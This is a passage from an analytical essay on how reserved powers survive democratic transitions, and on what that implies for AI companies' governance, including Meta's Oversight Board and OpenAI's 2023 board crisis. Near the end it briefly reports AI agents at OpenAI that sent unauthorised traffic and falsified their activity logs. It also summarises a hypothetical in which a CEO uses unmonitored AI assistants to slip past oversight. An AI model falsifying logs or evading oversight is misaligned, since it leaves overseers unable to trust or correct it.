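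Turkey's army, like Myanmar's, had written an electoral rule that later helped a party it distrusted. Evren's regime had kept small parties out of parliament by requiring 10 per cent of the national vote. In 2002 so many parties fell short that the AKP won nearly two thirds of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote.

The decisive confrontation came in April 2007, when the general staff posted a warning on its website against the AKP's candidate for president, Abdullah Gül, whose wife wore a headscarf. A few days later the Constitutional Court blocked parliament from electing him, on a disputed point about how many members had to be present. The government, which in earlier decades might have withdrawn, called an early general election, increased its share of the vote to 47 per cent and made Gül president. This showed other politicians that a party could defy the generals and win.

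The government still had reason to fear the judges, because in 2008 the Constitutional Court had come within one vote of banning the AKP. In 2010, 58 per cent of voters approved constitutional amendments that let civilian courts try officers for plotting coups and removed the immunity of the leaders of the 1980 coup. One of those leaders, Evren, received a life sentence in 2014. The amendments also enlarged the Constitutional Court and the board that appoints judges, and changed how members of both were chosen. The European Commission and many Turkish liberals welcomed the changes as a step away from military rule, while opponents warned that they would let the government fill the courts with its supporters.

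The courts were by then trying hundreds of officers. In 2012 one court convicted more than 300 of them of planning a coup in 2003, although digital documents supposedly written in 2003 bore traces of software released in 2007. A court acquitted the defendants at a retrial in 2015. By that time, followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen had filled many of their posts. Gülen's supporters in the police and courts had been allies of the government, but Erdoğan had since broken with them and accused them of fabricating the case.

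In July 2016 part of the Turkish army attempted a coup. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed Gülen's followers and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. It also put the heads of the army, navy and air force under the defence ministry. In April 2017, during the state of emergency, 51 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that abolished the post of prime minister. The president can now appoint ministers without parliament's approval, issue decrees and choose some members of the board that appoints judges. His party's majority in parliament has chosen most of the others.

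President Erdoğan now has more power over Turkey's army than any elected leader before him. This meets the definition of civilian control in *Transforming Civil-Military Relations* (Croissant 2021), which applies whether voters elected the civilian leaders or an autocracy selected them. The definition is useful for measuring officers' power, but it doesn't address who can stop the person giving them orders. Accountable control also requires a parliament that can refuse the defence budget, judges whom the president cannot replace when they rule against him, and a fair chance for his opponents to win an election. In March 2025 police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's strongest rival, days before his party was due to nominate him for president.

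Events partly supported some secular Turks' long-standing argument that only the army prevented one party from taking over the state. But the army was a poor safeguard. It had banned parties and jailed politicians itself, and its repeated interventions discouraged parties from building other checks on power. Weakening an army does not inevitably lead to a dominant president, since Portugal and Spain reduced their armies' powers without this result. In Turkey, the same reforms that reduced the army's influence increased the government's influence over the courts. The prospect of joining the European Union faded soon after membership talks began in 2005, and by 2017 few institutions could refuse Erdoğan anything important.

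### What the bargains bought

A bargain that eventually fails may still have been worth making. Myanmar's politics were freer between 2011 and 2021. The government released political prisoners and relaxed censorship, and Suu Kyi's party won 43 of the 45 seats contested in the 2012 by-elections. Foreign aid and investment rose sharply. Fearon and Francois argue that the 2015 election gave the winners real power over much of government, even though military officers kept some power without being accountable for it.

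Myanmar's opposition probably could not have gotten a better bargain, because an opposition that refuses to negotiate with a strong army often gets no transition. The army faced no growing protest movement in 2010 or 2015, and it had crushed earlier uprisings. Officers have often set many of the terms elsewhere too. In a study by Kuehn and Croissant that Croissant cites, armed forces had some or a dominant influence over 26 of the 29 transitions from military rule to democracy between 1974 and 2010.

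In 2017 the army drove about 750,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country, and Suu Kyi publicly defended it. The bargain let the army act without civilian permission and gave the operation an elected government's support abroad. Self thinks the generals never intended to let democracy develop fully. If so, the opposition was still right to use the opening, but foreign governments were too quick to treat it as a settled transition when they lifted sanctions.

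Indonesia is a better case than Turkey for accepting an imperfect bargain. Its reformers left the military's local commands and courts in place, and the country has since had more than two decades of competitive elections, with several peaceful changes of president. Turkey's reforms placed real limits on both the generals and the government, but only for a few years.

Sudan's deal is the hardest to defend, because civilians shared power for barely two years before a coup, whose leaders later started a far bloodier war. But the civilians who signed it in August 2019 had just seen the security forces kill protesters. Many opponents of the deal wanted to keep demonstrating until the generals gave way completely, and nobody can say how many more people would have died before that happened.

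## What cross-country data show about lasting reform

Researchers study Chile and Myanmar because of how much happened there, so the two countries may not be typical. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) tries to cover every country. It lists 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66 per cent), the new democracy began under a constitution inherited from the dictatorship before it. The share was just over half before 1950 and 70 per cent afterwards. It is lower in counts that include countries such as Canada, which had no earlier dictatorship.

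Albertus and Menaldo call a constitution "inherited" if the old regime adopted it before the first year of democracy. Like Cheibub and colleagues, they count a country as democratic only if power has changed hands between parties.

### How long inherited constitutions lasted

By 2006, 50 of the 80 constitutions had changed in some way, and 22 were still in force exactly as the old regime had left them. In the other eight cases, the democracy collapsed first. Many of the changes were minor. Ghana's 1996 amendment, for instance, dealt with dual citizenship and the hiring of civil servants. Albertus and Menaldo found only 12 constitutions with a major amendment that weakened the old elite, and 26 that governments later replaced or suspended.

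They conclude that elected governments rarely undo these bargains quickly. The dates in their list only partly support this. The 12 major amendments came a median of seven or eight years after the transition, but 21 of the 26 replacements and suspensions came within five years. New governments seem to have their best chance of discarding the old rulers' constitution almost immediately after the transition, as Spain did in 1978. A constitution that survives the first five years can last for decades, and Sweden's lasted 63 years.

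Albertus and Menaldo think that later changes often have to wait until the last dictator dies. While he lives, his former colleagues can rally round him, and some rules, such as lifelong Senate seats, exist for his benefit. They estimate that his death raises the yearly rate of constitutional change to 2.56 times its previous level. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 347 country-years of data. Values from about 1.2 to 5.4 times are reasonably compatible with the data (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

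As a check, they ran the same test on caretaker leaders who had held office for less than a year to organise elections. These leaders' deaths should make no difference, and the test found no clear effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for dictators. The main result, which includes minor amendments, weakens somewhat when only major ones are counted.

Economic growth also seems to matter. After the dictator died, the rate of constitutional change was about 70 per cent higher for each year of unusually poor growth in the previous five. Poor growth had no clear effect while he was alive.

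Dictators' deaths explain little about the best-known cases, however. The last dictators of Chile, Turkey, Poland and Brazil were all alive when elected governments made the main changes. Pinochet, for example, died in December 2006, more than a year after Chile abolished its appointed senators.

### Who benefited

A constitution that outlasts a dictatorship appears to protect the former dictator. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that former dictators were less likely to face exile, prison or death if their constitution stayed in force. In the book, they report that 19 of the 113 dictators who were last in power before a transition were punished in one of these ways. After adjustment for differences between leaders and countries, punishment was about 25 per cent less likely under an inherited constitution.

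The link is fairly fragile. If inherited constitutions made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 2 per cent of the time, or about 8 per cent when the analysis also adjusts for the type of dictatorship.

The data also record punishment only during the first year after a leader loses office, which is too short to judge whether protection lasts. They therefore count South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan and Turkey's Kenan Evren as unpunished. Chun left office in 1988 and was sentenced to death in 1996, although the sentence was commuted a year later. Evren received a life sentence more than thirty years after the handover.

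Albertus and Menaldo also examined taxes and public spending. They compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as geography. The table gives their estimates in percentage points of national income, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Measure | Inherited constitution, compared with a democracy's own | Amended inherited constitution, compared with an unamended one |
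|---|---|---|
| Government spending | −1.8 (−2.4 to −1.2) | +3.3 (+1.8 to +4.7) |
| Social spending | −0.5 (−0.9 to −0.1) | +3.8 (+2.1 to +5.5) |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | −0.6 (−0.9 to −0.2) | +2.2 (+1.0 to +3.4) |

Some of these effects are large, but the constitution may not be their only cause. Countries that amended an inherited constitution later had social spending about two percentage points of national income higher than democracies that had written their own. If the old constitution had been the only thing holding spending down, amending it should only have raised spending to the same level. Albertus and Menaldo suggest that amending a constitution takes a lot of organisation, and that groups strong enough to do it then push for more. That is plausible, but groups that strong might have raised spending without any amendment.

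### Democracies that began with protest

The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1984 that mass movements had seldom, if ever, created a democracy that lasted. If he was right, a deal with the old rulers would be the safer route, even if it left them with some privileges.

The sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested this claim on 112 new democracies in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010. The Watson Institute's *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018) summarises his finding that democracies that grew out of mass mobilisation were more likely to survive than those that began without it. Contexts' *Nonviolent Protests and the Formation of Democracies* adds that new democracies had better chances of survival when the unarmed campaigns before them had lasted longer.

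Kadivar's explanation is that a movement must build an organisation to keep going for years. The organisation trains leaders who later enter government, and its members can hold them to account. He and two colleagues have linked longer campaigns to better as well as longer-lived democracy. They found improvements on five measures, including social equality and the quality of elections, according to the Watson Institute's *Watson Postdoctoral Fellows New Working Paper, 'The Long March'*.

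*The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023), a review of Kadivar's later book, objects that he does not explain why some countries with only short campaigns have stayed democratic for decades while others have not. Wealth may be part of the explanation. In *A Duration Analysis of Democratic Transitions and Authoritarian Backslides*, Alemán and Yang studied 1970 to 1999 and found that opposition movements did the most to bring democracy about, and that economic and social development did by far the most to protect it afterwards.

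Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman cautiously side more with Kadivar than with Huntington. They compared 78 transitions and 25 returns to authoritarian rule since 1980, separating transitions that mass protest forced on rulers from those that elites began. Elite-led transitions came about when a rival faction pushed for change, when rulers moved early to prevent trouble, or when small institutional reforms added up. They thought democracies that grew out of mass mobilisation might restrain their leaders more than those that came from bargains among elites.

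*Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has varied over time, so an average over several decades may be a poor guide to the present. This finding is about whether protest brings democracy about, so it does not show that Kadivar was wrong about how long democracy lasts afterwards.

The same limit applies to research on ruling parties. Berker Kavasoglu links well-organised ruling parties to a better chance that a transition from autocracy ends in democracy, using party data from V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that asks country experts to score political institutions. This supports Slater and Wong's argument about strong parties, but it does not show how long the resulting democracies last.

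### Consolidation or luck

A democracy that has lasted twenty years may be secure, or it may have been lucky. Milan Svolik proposed a way to separate the two in 2008. He assumed that some democracies are consolidated, meaning that they no longer face any real risk of a return to authoritarian rule, while the others could fail in any year. The share of democracies still standing after *t* years is then

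S(t) = c + (1 − c)s(t)

where *c* is the share that is consolidated and *s(t)* is the chance that an unconsolidated democracy has survived for *t* years.

Suppose that 40 per cent of new democracies are consolidated from the start and that 5 per cent of the others fail each year. After twenty years, 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of the unconsolidated ones remain. The share of all the democracies that survive is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.36, or about 62 per cent. Of these survivors, 0.4 ÷ 0.62, or about 65 per cent, are consolidated. The other 35 per cent still have a 5 per cent risk of failing each year.

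| Years since the transition | Still democratic | Share of survivors that are consolidated | Survivors that fail in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 76% | 53% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 61% | 65% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 48% | 84% | 0.8% |

The failure rate in the last column falls steadily, even though no country in this example becomes any safer. It falls because the vulnerable democracies drop out, leaving a growing share of secure ones. Real democracies may well grow stronger as people get used to them, but a falling failure rate does not prove it.

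We also cannot infer *c* from the number of survivors. If no democracy were consolidated and each had a 2.4 per cent chance of failing every year, about 61 per cent would survive for twenty years, as in the previous example. The two cases differ only later, when 48 per cent would survive for forty years in the previous example and 38 per cent in this one. In data that run from 1960 to 2010, like Kadivar's, only countries that became democratic by 1970 could have been observed for forty years.

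Using data from real cases, Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that came before all affected whether a democracy consolidated. Among democracies that had not consolidated, only recessions affected when they failed.

There are two ways to interpret Kadivar's result. Long campaigns might make more democracies secure, which would raise *c*, or they might lower the yearly risk for democracies that remain vulnerable, perhaps because former protesters are ready to return to the streets. An ordinary survival analysis cannot distinguish between them. The difference matters in practice because in the second case the protection would fade as the protesters grew old.

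### Selection and reverse causation

These survival studies include only countries that became democracies. Kadivar's 112 cases therefore leave out long protest campaigns that a dictator crushed and negotiations that collapsed before any election. Movements that last for years and then win are probably unusually well organised, and they may operate in countries that already had strong unions or churches. These institutions could help democracy survive even if the length of the campaign made no difference.

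Short campaigns raise the opposite problem. A regime that falls after two weeks of protest may have been ruling a state that barely functioned, which its elected successor inherits. The new democracy may then fail because the state is weak, but the data would show only a short campaign followed by a failure.

Dictatorships that leave a constitution behind also differ from those that don't. An army strong enough to dictate a constitution is probably strong enough to protect its retired generals without one. In 2014, Albertus and Menaldo tried to address this problem with instrumental variables. The method requires something that affects whether the old regime leaves a constitution behind but has no other connection with how the next government treats the old regime's leaders. They used the strength of the state and of the legislature under the dictatorship.

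A strong state and an effective legislature both predict inherited constitutions. In their later book, an effective legislature raises the rate of transition to democracy under an inherited constitution by 83 per cent. But a strong state also has capable police and prosecutors, who can affect a former dictator's chances of going to prison whatever the constitution says. The legislature may also have a separate effect if its members stay in politics and protect their old leader. This approach reduces the problem of reverse causation but probably doesn't solve it.

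### What counts as elite-led

Researchers also disagree about which transitions the old rulers controlled. Albertus and Menaldo open their book with South Africa, where the outgoing apartheid government secured five years of power-sharing and job protection for soldiers and civil servants. Kadivar uses South Africa as his example of a long popular struggle that produced a durable democracy. Both descriptions are accurate. South Africa is not among the 122 transitions, presumably because the African National Congress had not lost an election by 2006.

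Several other countries fit their categories badly:

- South Korea's constitution counts as inherited, although civilians drafted it, because it dates from 1987 and the data begin South Korean democracy in 1988.
- Portugal's constitution counts as democratic, although it gave the Council of the Revolution its powers.
- Brazil counts as having replaced its inherited constitution in 1988, but the army had lobbied its way into the new one.
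- Indonesia appears as a country with no major popular amendment, despite the 2002 change that required voters to elect every member of parliament.

Albertus and Menaldo argue that classifying cases as they did Portugal works against their theory, because it puts some of the old rulers' influence on the democratic side of the comparison. That is a fair argument for Portugal, but for South Korea they count a constitution that civilians negotiated as the old regime's work. It is hard to say which way such errors bias the results overall.

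A yes-or-no label also doesn't record what the rulers intended. Treisman found that most democratisations involved a serious mistake, including many that would be labelled elite-led.

### Elections can last while the army stays independent

Most of these studies count Chile as a surviving democracy from 1990, although its president could not dismiss the head of the army until 2005. As Contexts describes it, Kadivar's measure counts a democracy as failed when somebody takes power by means other than elections. By that standard, Turkey's democracy has not failed under Erdoğan, who has won every presidential election he has contested. An elected leader who takes over the courts does not count as a failure in the data unless he also stops holding elections.

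The constitutional data come closer to measuring military power, but they include few relevant cases. Of the 12 major amendments in Albertus and Menaldo's list, only three reduced the army's role. El Salvador's 1992 amendment was part of a civil war settlement, and Panama abolished its army in 1994, after an American invasion had already destroyed it. Only Chile's amendment came through ordinary politics. Most of the other nine widened the right to vote, changed electoral rules or made it easier to take over land. Three cases are far too few to establish statistically when civilians manage to take back powers that an army has reserved for itself.

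These studies also treat a constitution or a transition as a single unit, although most bargains contain a dozen separate protections that disappear at different times. Chile's copper law lasted until 2019, but a dataset with one line for Chile's constitution would record the bargain as ending with the first major amendment in 2005. A better test would follow each reserved power separately and record every attempt to use it or take it away. It would also need to include powers that nobody ever challenged, which are as hard to interpret in a dataset as in a single country.

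## How far evidence about states applies to companies

Founders can reserve powers for themselves much as a junta can, but their company is subject to a state's laws. A judge can order a company's leaders to keep a promise, whereas nobody could make Myanmar's generals keep theirs. In this respect, reforms at companies are probably more likely to last than the evidence from states suggests. They may be less likely to last in other respects, because voters played a large part in removing reserved powers in states and companies have no comparable electorate.

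The statistical evidence about states applies least to companies. Albertus and Menaldo studied 122 transitions, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and their governance arrangements are at most about ten years old. The reasoning about who would lose what by breaking a rule still applies.

| In a state | Nearest counterpart in a company | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Shareholders | Votes come with shares, so one person can hold most of them |
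| Courts | The state's courts | Company leaders do not choose the judges, but few people can sue |
| Army | Staff with scarce skills | They can leave for a rival but cannot take over by force |
| Taxpayers | Investors and customers | They can take their money elsewhere |
| No higher authority | Legislatures and regulators | They can impose limits that the company cannot lift |

### Courts, votes and money

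Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022 and tried to withdraw in July. Twitter sued him in Delaware, and he completed the purchase in October, before the trial. A ruler who broke a promise that large could have ignored the judge. But Musk had promised a definite price to people who could sue for it. A promise to develop AI safely is far vaguer, and the public usually cannot sue over it.

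Companies can also change which state's law governs them. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla, and in June the shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas.

Elections helped to remove reserved powers in Chile and Poland because the old rulers' allies feared losing. A founder with most of the votes doesn't have that fear. Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of the votes at Meta since before the company went public in 2012, so the other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot outvote him. Where no founder has a majority, shareholders can replace the board, but most of them bought their shares to make money. A safety limit that reduces profits costs them money, and most of the people who benefit from it have no vote.

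Unlike a government, which can tax, a growing company has to raise money from investors, who may want its rules changed in return. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large can't easily hold back a product.

Competition adds to the pressure, since each company can slow itself down but not its rivals. Countries compete too, but a country whose constitution puts it at a disadvantage rarely disappears within five years. A company held back by its own limits might go out of business in that time, and those limits would then no longer constrain anyone.

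Rapid technical change makes limits on AI developers harder to write. Chile's constitution could set the number of senators, and that number would still mean the same thing twenty years later. A rule about AI may depend on a test that every new model passes by next year, so someone, usually the company, has to keep rewriting the rule. A lock on amendments that stops the company from weakening the rule could also stop the company from fixing it.

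### Hall's enlightened absolutists

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long document about how its AI model, Claude, should behave. Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, compared the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but answered to nobody. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at any time. Hall, a political economist who has helped Meta design its oversight of online content, thinks AI companies should write constitutions for themselves instead of for their products.

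He takes three principles from the history of states. Power should be divided so that those who hold one part can block those who hold another. Limits on power should be self-enforcing, as North and Weingast argued England's were after 1688. And institutions should outlast the people who create them.

Frederick's Prussia only partly supports the idea that an absolute ruler's reforms end when he dies. In 1788, two years after his death, his successor restricted preaching and tightened censorship. But a legal code that Frederick had commissioned took effect in 1794, and much of it remained in force until 1900. Judges and officials relied on the code every day, which probably made it harder to abandon than Frederick's policy of tolerance.

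As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic have an outside board of five to seven people. Its job would be to stop anyone, whether the company, a government or an AI system, from using AI to set up a dictatorship. A contract would guarantee it access to safety tests, deployment decisions and internal discussions. The board, or employees through a formal petition, could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review. Failing that, Hall would accept a board that could warn the public.

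Hall's board would be a real limit on Anthropic if the company could not dismiss the members or change the contract alone. It is less clear that this limit would be self-enforcing. England's Parliament could refuse to renew the king's taxes. The board could sue or complain publicly, but it would hold nothing that Anthropic needs. Employees have more leverage because the company needs their work.

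One objection Hall considers is that ordinary corporate governance already restrains drug makers and nuclear operators. He replies that an AI company might become too powerful for regulators or competitors to restrain, so the limits have to be in place before then. That is a good reason to act early. But a company that could defy regulators could also defy a board that relies on courts to enforce its contract, so Hall's reply gives little reason to expect the board to restrain a company that powerful.

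He answers the objection that governments should do this job by saying that companies often regulate themselves and need not wait for governments. That is fair, although voluntary limits can also help a company avoid compulsory ones. According to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, Zuckerberg once saw Meta's outside board as protection against regulation.

The hardest objection is that a company that restrains itself will lose to rivals that don't. Hall suggests that the first company to accept outside oversight would set a standard that others would feel pressure to match. Meta's experience counts against this, since no other platform had hired its Oversight Board five years after the board began work. Hall also suggests a conditional promise, in which Anthropic would accept a body with power to halt its work once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same.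 Such a promise is easy to make, but it constrains nobody until every company has agreed, and each can wait for the others.

Finally, Hall argues that credible limits might help a company grow, as they helped England. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because England's limits protected its lenders, who then lent more, while a 90-day delay would protect the public, partly at investors' expense. The delay would more plausibly attract researchers, since several have left AI companies over safety.

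### Meta's Oversight Board

Hall mentions Meta's Oversight Board as a working example of outside enforcement by contract. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced an independent trust to pay for the board, which took its first cases a year later. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta must obey unless that would break the law. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the board's members and may not remove them for their decisions about content. Changing the charter requires agreement from Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board.

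So Meta cannot lift this limit alone, and the board has used its power in more than 200 published decisions. Few companies have accepted a limit as strong, but the board's power is very narrow. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records 65 decisions and 558,235 appeals in 2024, about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reports a case in which the board could urge Meta to change its rules but could not force it to. Meta had removed two videos that drew attention to sexual harassment on buses, and it restored them after the board stepped in. But it would not let its systems recommend the videos to other users. The board thought this defeated the purpose of the videos and urged Meta to change its rules.

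Meta must reply to such recommendations but need not follow them. By August 2025 the board had made 317. Published information showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out 47, together about a third. It had declined, omitted or reframed 72. The annual report's headline figure is 74 per cent because it also counts work in progress and things Meta said it already did. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, put the share that Meta had adopted "either whole or in part" at roughly 75 per cent. That is higher than the board's own table supports.

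Meta made its biggest policy change without the Oversight Board. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Platformer reports that the announcement blindsided the board, which at first welcomed the news about fact-checking. In April the board complained in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had not broken the charter, because the board judges posts by policies that Meta writes. Meta's control over policy is analogous to a reserved domain in a democratic transition.

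Meta did later ask the Oversight Board for non-binding advice on using the replacement, notes written by users, in other countries. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the board listed places where Meta should delay or avoid using the notes, such as countries at war.

Meta also controls the board's future income, because it can decline to add money to the trust, though it cannot take back what it has already put in. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta then cut the funding in 2026 and told members it might stop paying after 2028. In May 2026 Meta agreed to fund the board through 2028. The board did not disclose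 the amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts it at $13 million.

In England after 1688 the king received the short-term grants, whereas at Meta the Oversight Board receives them and the company decides whether to renew them. The law professor Kate Klonick, who has followed the board since its creation, told Platformer that this makes members less willing to push back. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the board became more tolerant of harmful speech after Meta changed its rules. But in the same set of rulings, the board ordered Meta to remove two anti-migrant posts and three that supported riots in Britain. It is hard to say whether money contributed to the shift the article describes.

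Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up outside bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, published reasons and some binding decisions. Meta's Oversight Board already has most of this. But it has no guaranteed funding after 2028 and cannot decide the policies it applies, so an AI company could copy nearly the whole design and still be free to change its most important rules.

Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive for the Oversight Board's whole existence, but what he wants has changed. The board kept its power over individual posts but could not stop the new policies.

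A court can do more than Meta's board. In October 2026, days before the second round of Brazil's presidential election, Lula's campaign accused Meta of suppressing his posts. Brazil's top electoral court gave the company 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally. A day later, the board criticised Meta's repeated mistakes around elections and urged it to do better, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026).

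### Companies owned by foundations

Founders in northern Europe have been leaving companies to foundations for well over a century. The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery. He had the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters choose the foundation's board, and it still does, so the limit he set has lasted more than 130 years after his death. The people who choose the board don't work for the company.

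Carlsberg also shows how the need for capital can loosen such a limit. The foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the company's shares. In 2007, while large brewers were buying up smaller ones, the foundation changed the charter to require a majority of the votes but only a quarter of the shares. This let Carlsberg raise money from other investors for a large takeover.

The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. But founders usually give away companies that have already succeeded, so the comparison can favour foundations even if they make no difference. A company can also survive for a century while its founder's purpose fades. And an industry like brewing changes slowly enough for an owner to wait out a bad decade, which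 may not be true of AI.

A dispute at the drug maker Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can exercise real power over a company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the company's shares but controls about three quarters of the votes. In 2025 the company was losing sales of weight-loss drugs to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had more than halved. The foundation wanted to replace more of the directors than the board would accept. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. In November the foundation used its votes to elect its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of the company as well.

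The directors could not resist the foundation, so its control was clearly real. But the foundation used that control to try to revive the business, and one man now chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company. Foundation ownership can stop outside investors from taking over a company, but it does less to restrain the people who run the foundation.

### Fifty older checks

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to notice a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit it in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, Meta's board has control over some posts but not policy, and an outside evaluator who can only publish a warning has no control.

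In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents they were testing, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, even someone with full authority to stop the tests would have had little reason to do so.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to start by publishing who can say no and whether anyone has used or tested that power. To show that small first steps can work, they list fifty older checks, including football referees, the Roman tribunes' veto and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. They conclude that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

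The list does not establish this, because it sorts the checks by question, such as who inside an organisation can say no, and does not record who adopted each rule first. Some entries plainly do not fit the claim. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, and England's barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta.

The examples on the list are also famous ones, ranked by how well known they are. They include some failures of checks that people still use, such as Enron's auditor and the regulator that let Boeing approve much of its own 737 MAX. But the list leaves out rules that one company adopted and quietly dropped, and without counting those, nobody can tell how often a modest start leads to further reform. Rosenbacke and colleagues do call the examples illustrative and disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions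 of this kind.

Their account of New York's banks is a closer precedent for AI companies. Before the United States had a central bank, the city's banks settled payments through a joint clearing house. It examined members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house to do business. AI companies have no such body, though the firms that sell them computing power could perhaps play a similar role.

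### If AI does the staff's work

Company leaders depend on their staff much as the plotters of Spain's 1981 coup attempt depended on other commanders. Skilled employees can refuse a task, warn outsiders or leave for a rival. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for a rival in support of the chief executive, whom the board had dismissed. Staff can therefore protect a leader from formal limits as well as restrain one.

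If AI systems did most of the work, a walkout would harm the company much less. A chief executive who could replace his staff with AI would have less reason to listen to them, just as Edward I had less reason to spare his old lenders once he had new ones. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a chief executive who uses unmonitored AI assistants to get around the company's security and oversight. This scenario is hypothetical, and there is little direct evidence yet on how automation affects the balance of power inside companies.

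Some effects could go the other way. AI systems can leave fuller records than spoken conversations do. But the agents tested at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs, so a separate system would have to keep the records. Developers can also train a model to refuse improper orders. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic, but the company could train that refusal out of a later model.

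The employees who remained might each matter more, particularly those who controlled access to the most powerful models. But a chief executive would find it easier to win over or replace twenty people than two thousand. That would also weaken Hall's employee petition, because the people who signed it could no longer threaten to stop the company's work.

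## OpenAI: who controls the board

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the legal right to do so, but a threatened staff walkout led to his return five days later. The nonprofit has formally controlled OpenAI since 2015, although it now has a direct say over far fewer decisions.

### The founders argue over control

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit all of humanity. By 2017 they had decided that donations would not pay for enough computing power and had begun to plan a for-profit company.

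Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive. He said his control would fade quickly as the company grew. That September, Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Sutskever also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive.

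This was a version of the commitment problem. Musk may have meant to give up his majority, but nobody could have forced him to once he had it. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that in early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. His co-founders refused, and he left the board that year, having given OpenAI $38 million.

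In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary without giving any founder a controlling stake. The nonprofit's board managed it, investors had no vote on directors, and Altman took no shares. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later, but it had no seat on the board and no rights to AGI.

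### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. As *Non-profit motives* explains, the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

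The people who wanted Altman back had no vote on the board, but the company could not run without them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

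Microsoft made the threat believable by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. Some investors considered suing. Their case was weak because OpenAI had warned them to view their investment as something like a donation, but they could do OpenAI plenty of harm by refusing to invest more.

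The directors could have held out, and OpenAI would have been harmless without its staff. But its researchers would have been building similar systems at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to put humanity first. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority, but unlike England's Parliament after 1688, they did not control the money. They also did not control the computers or the labour.

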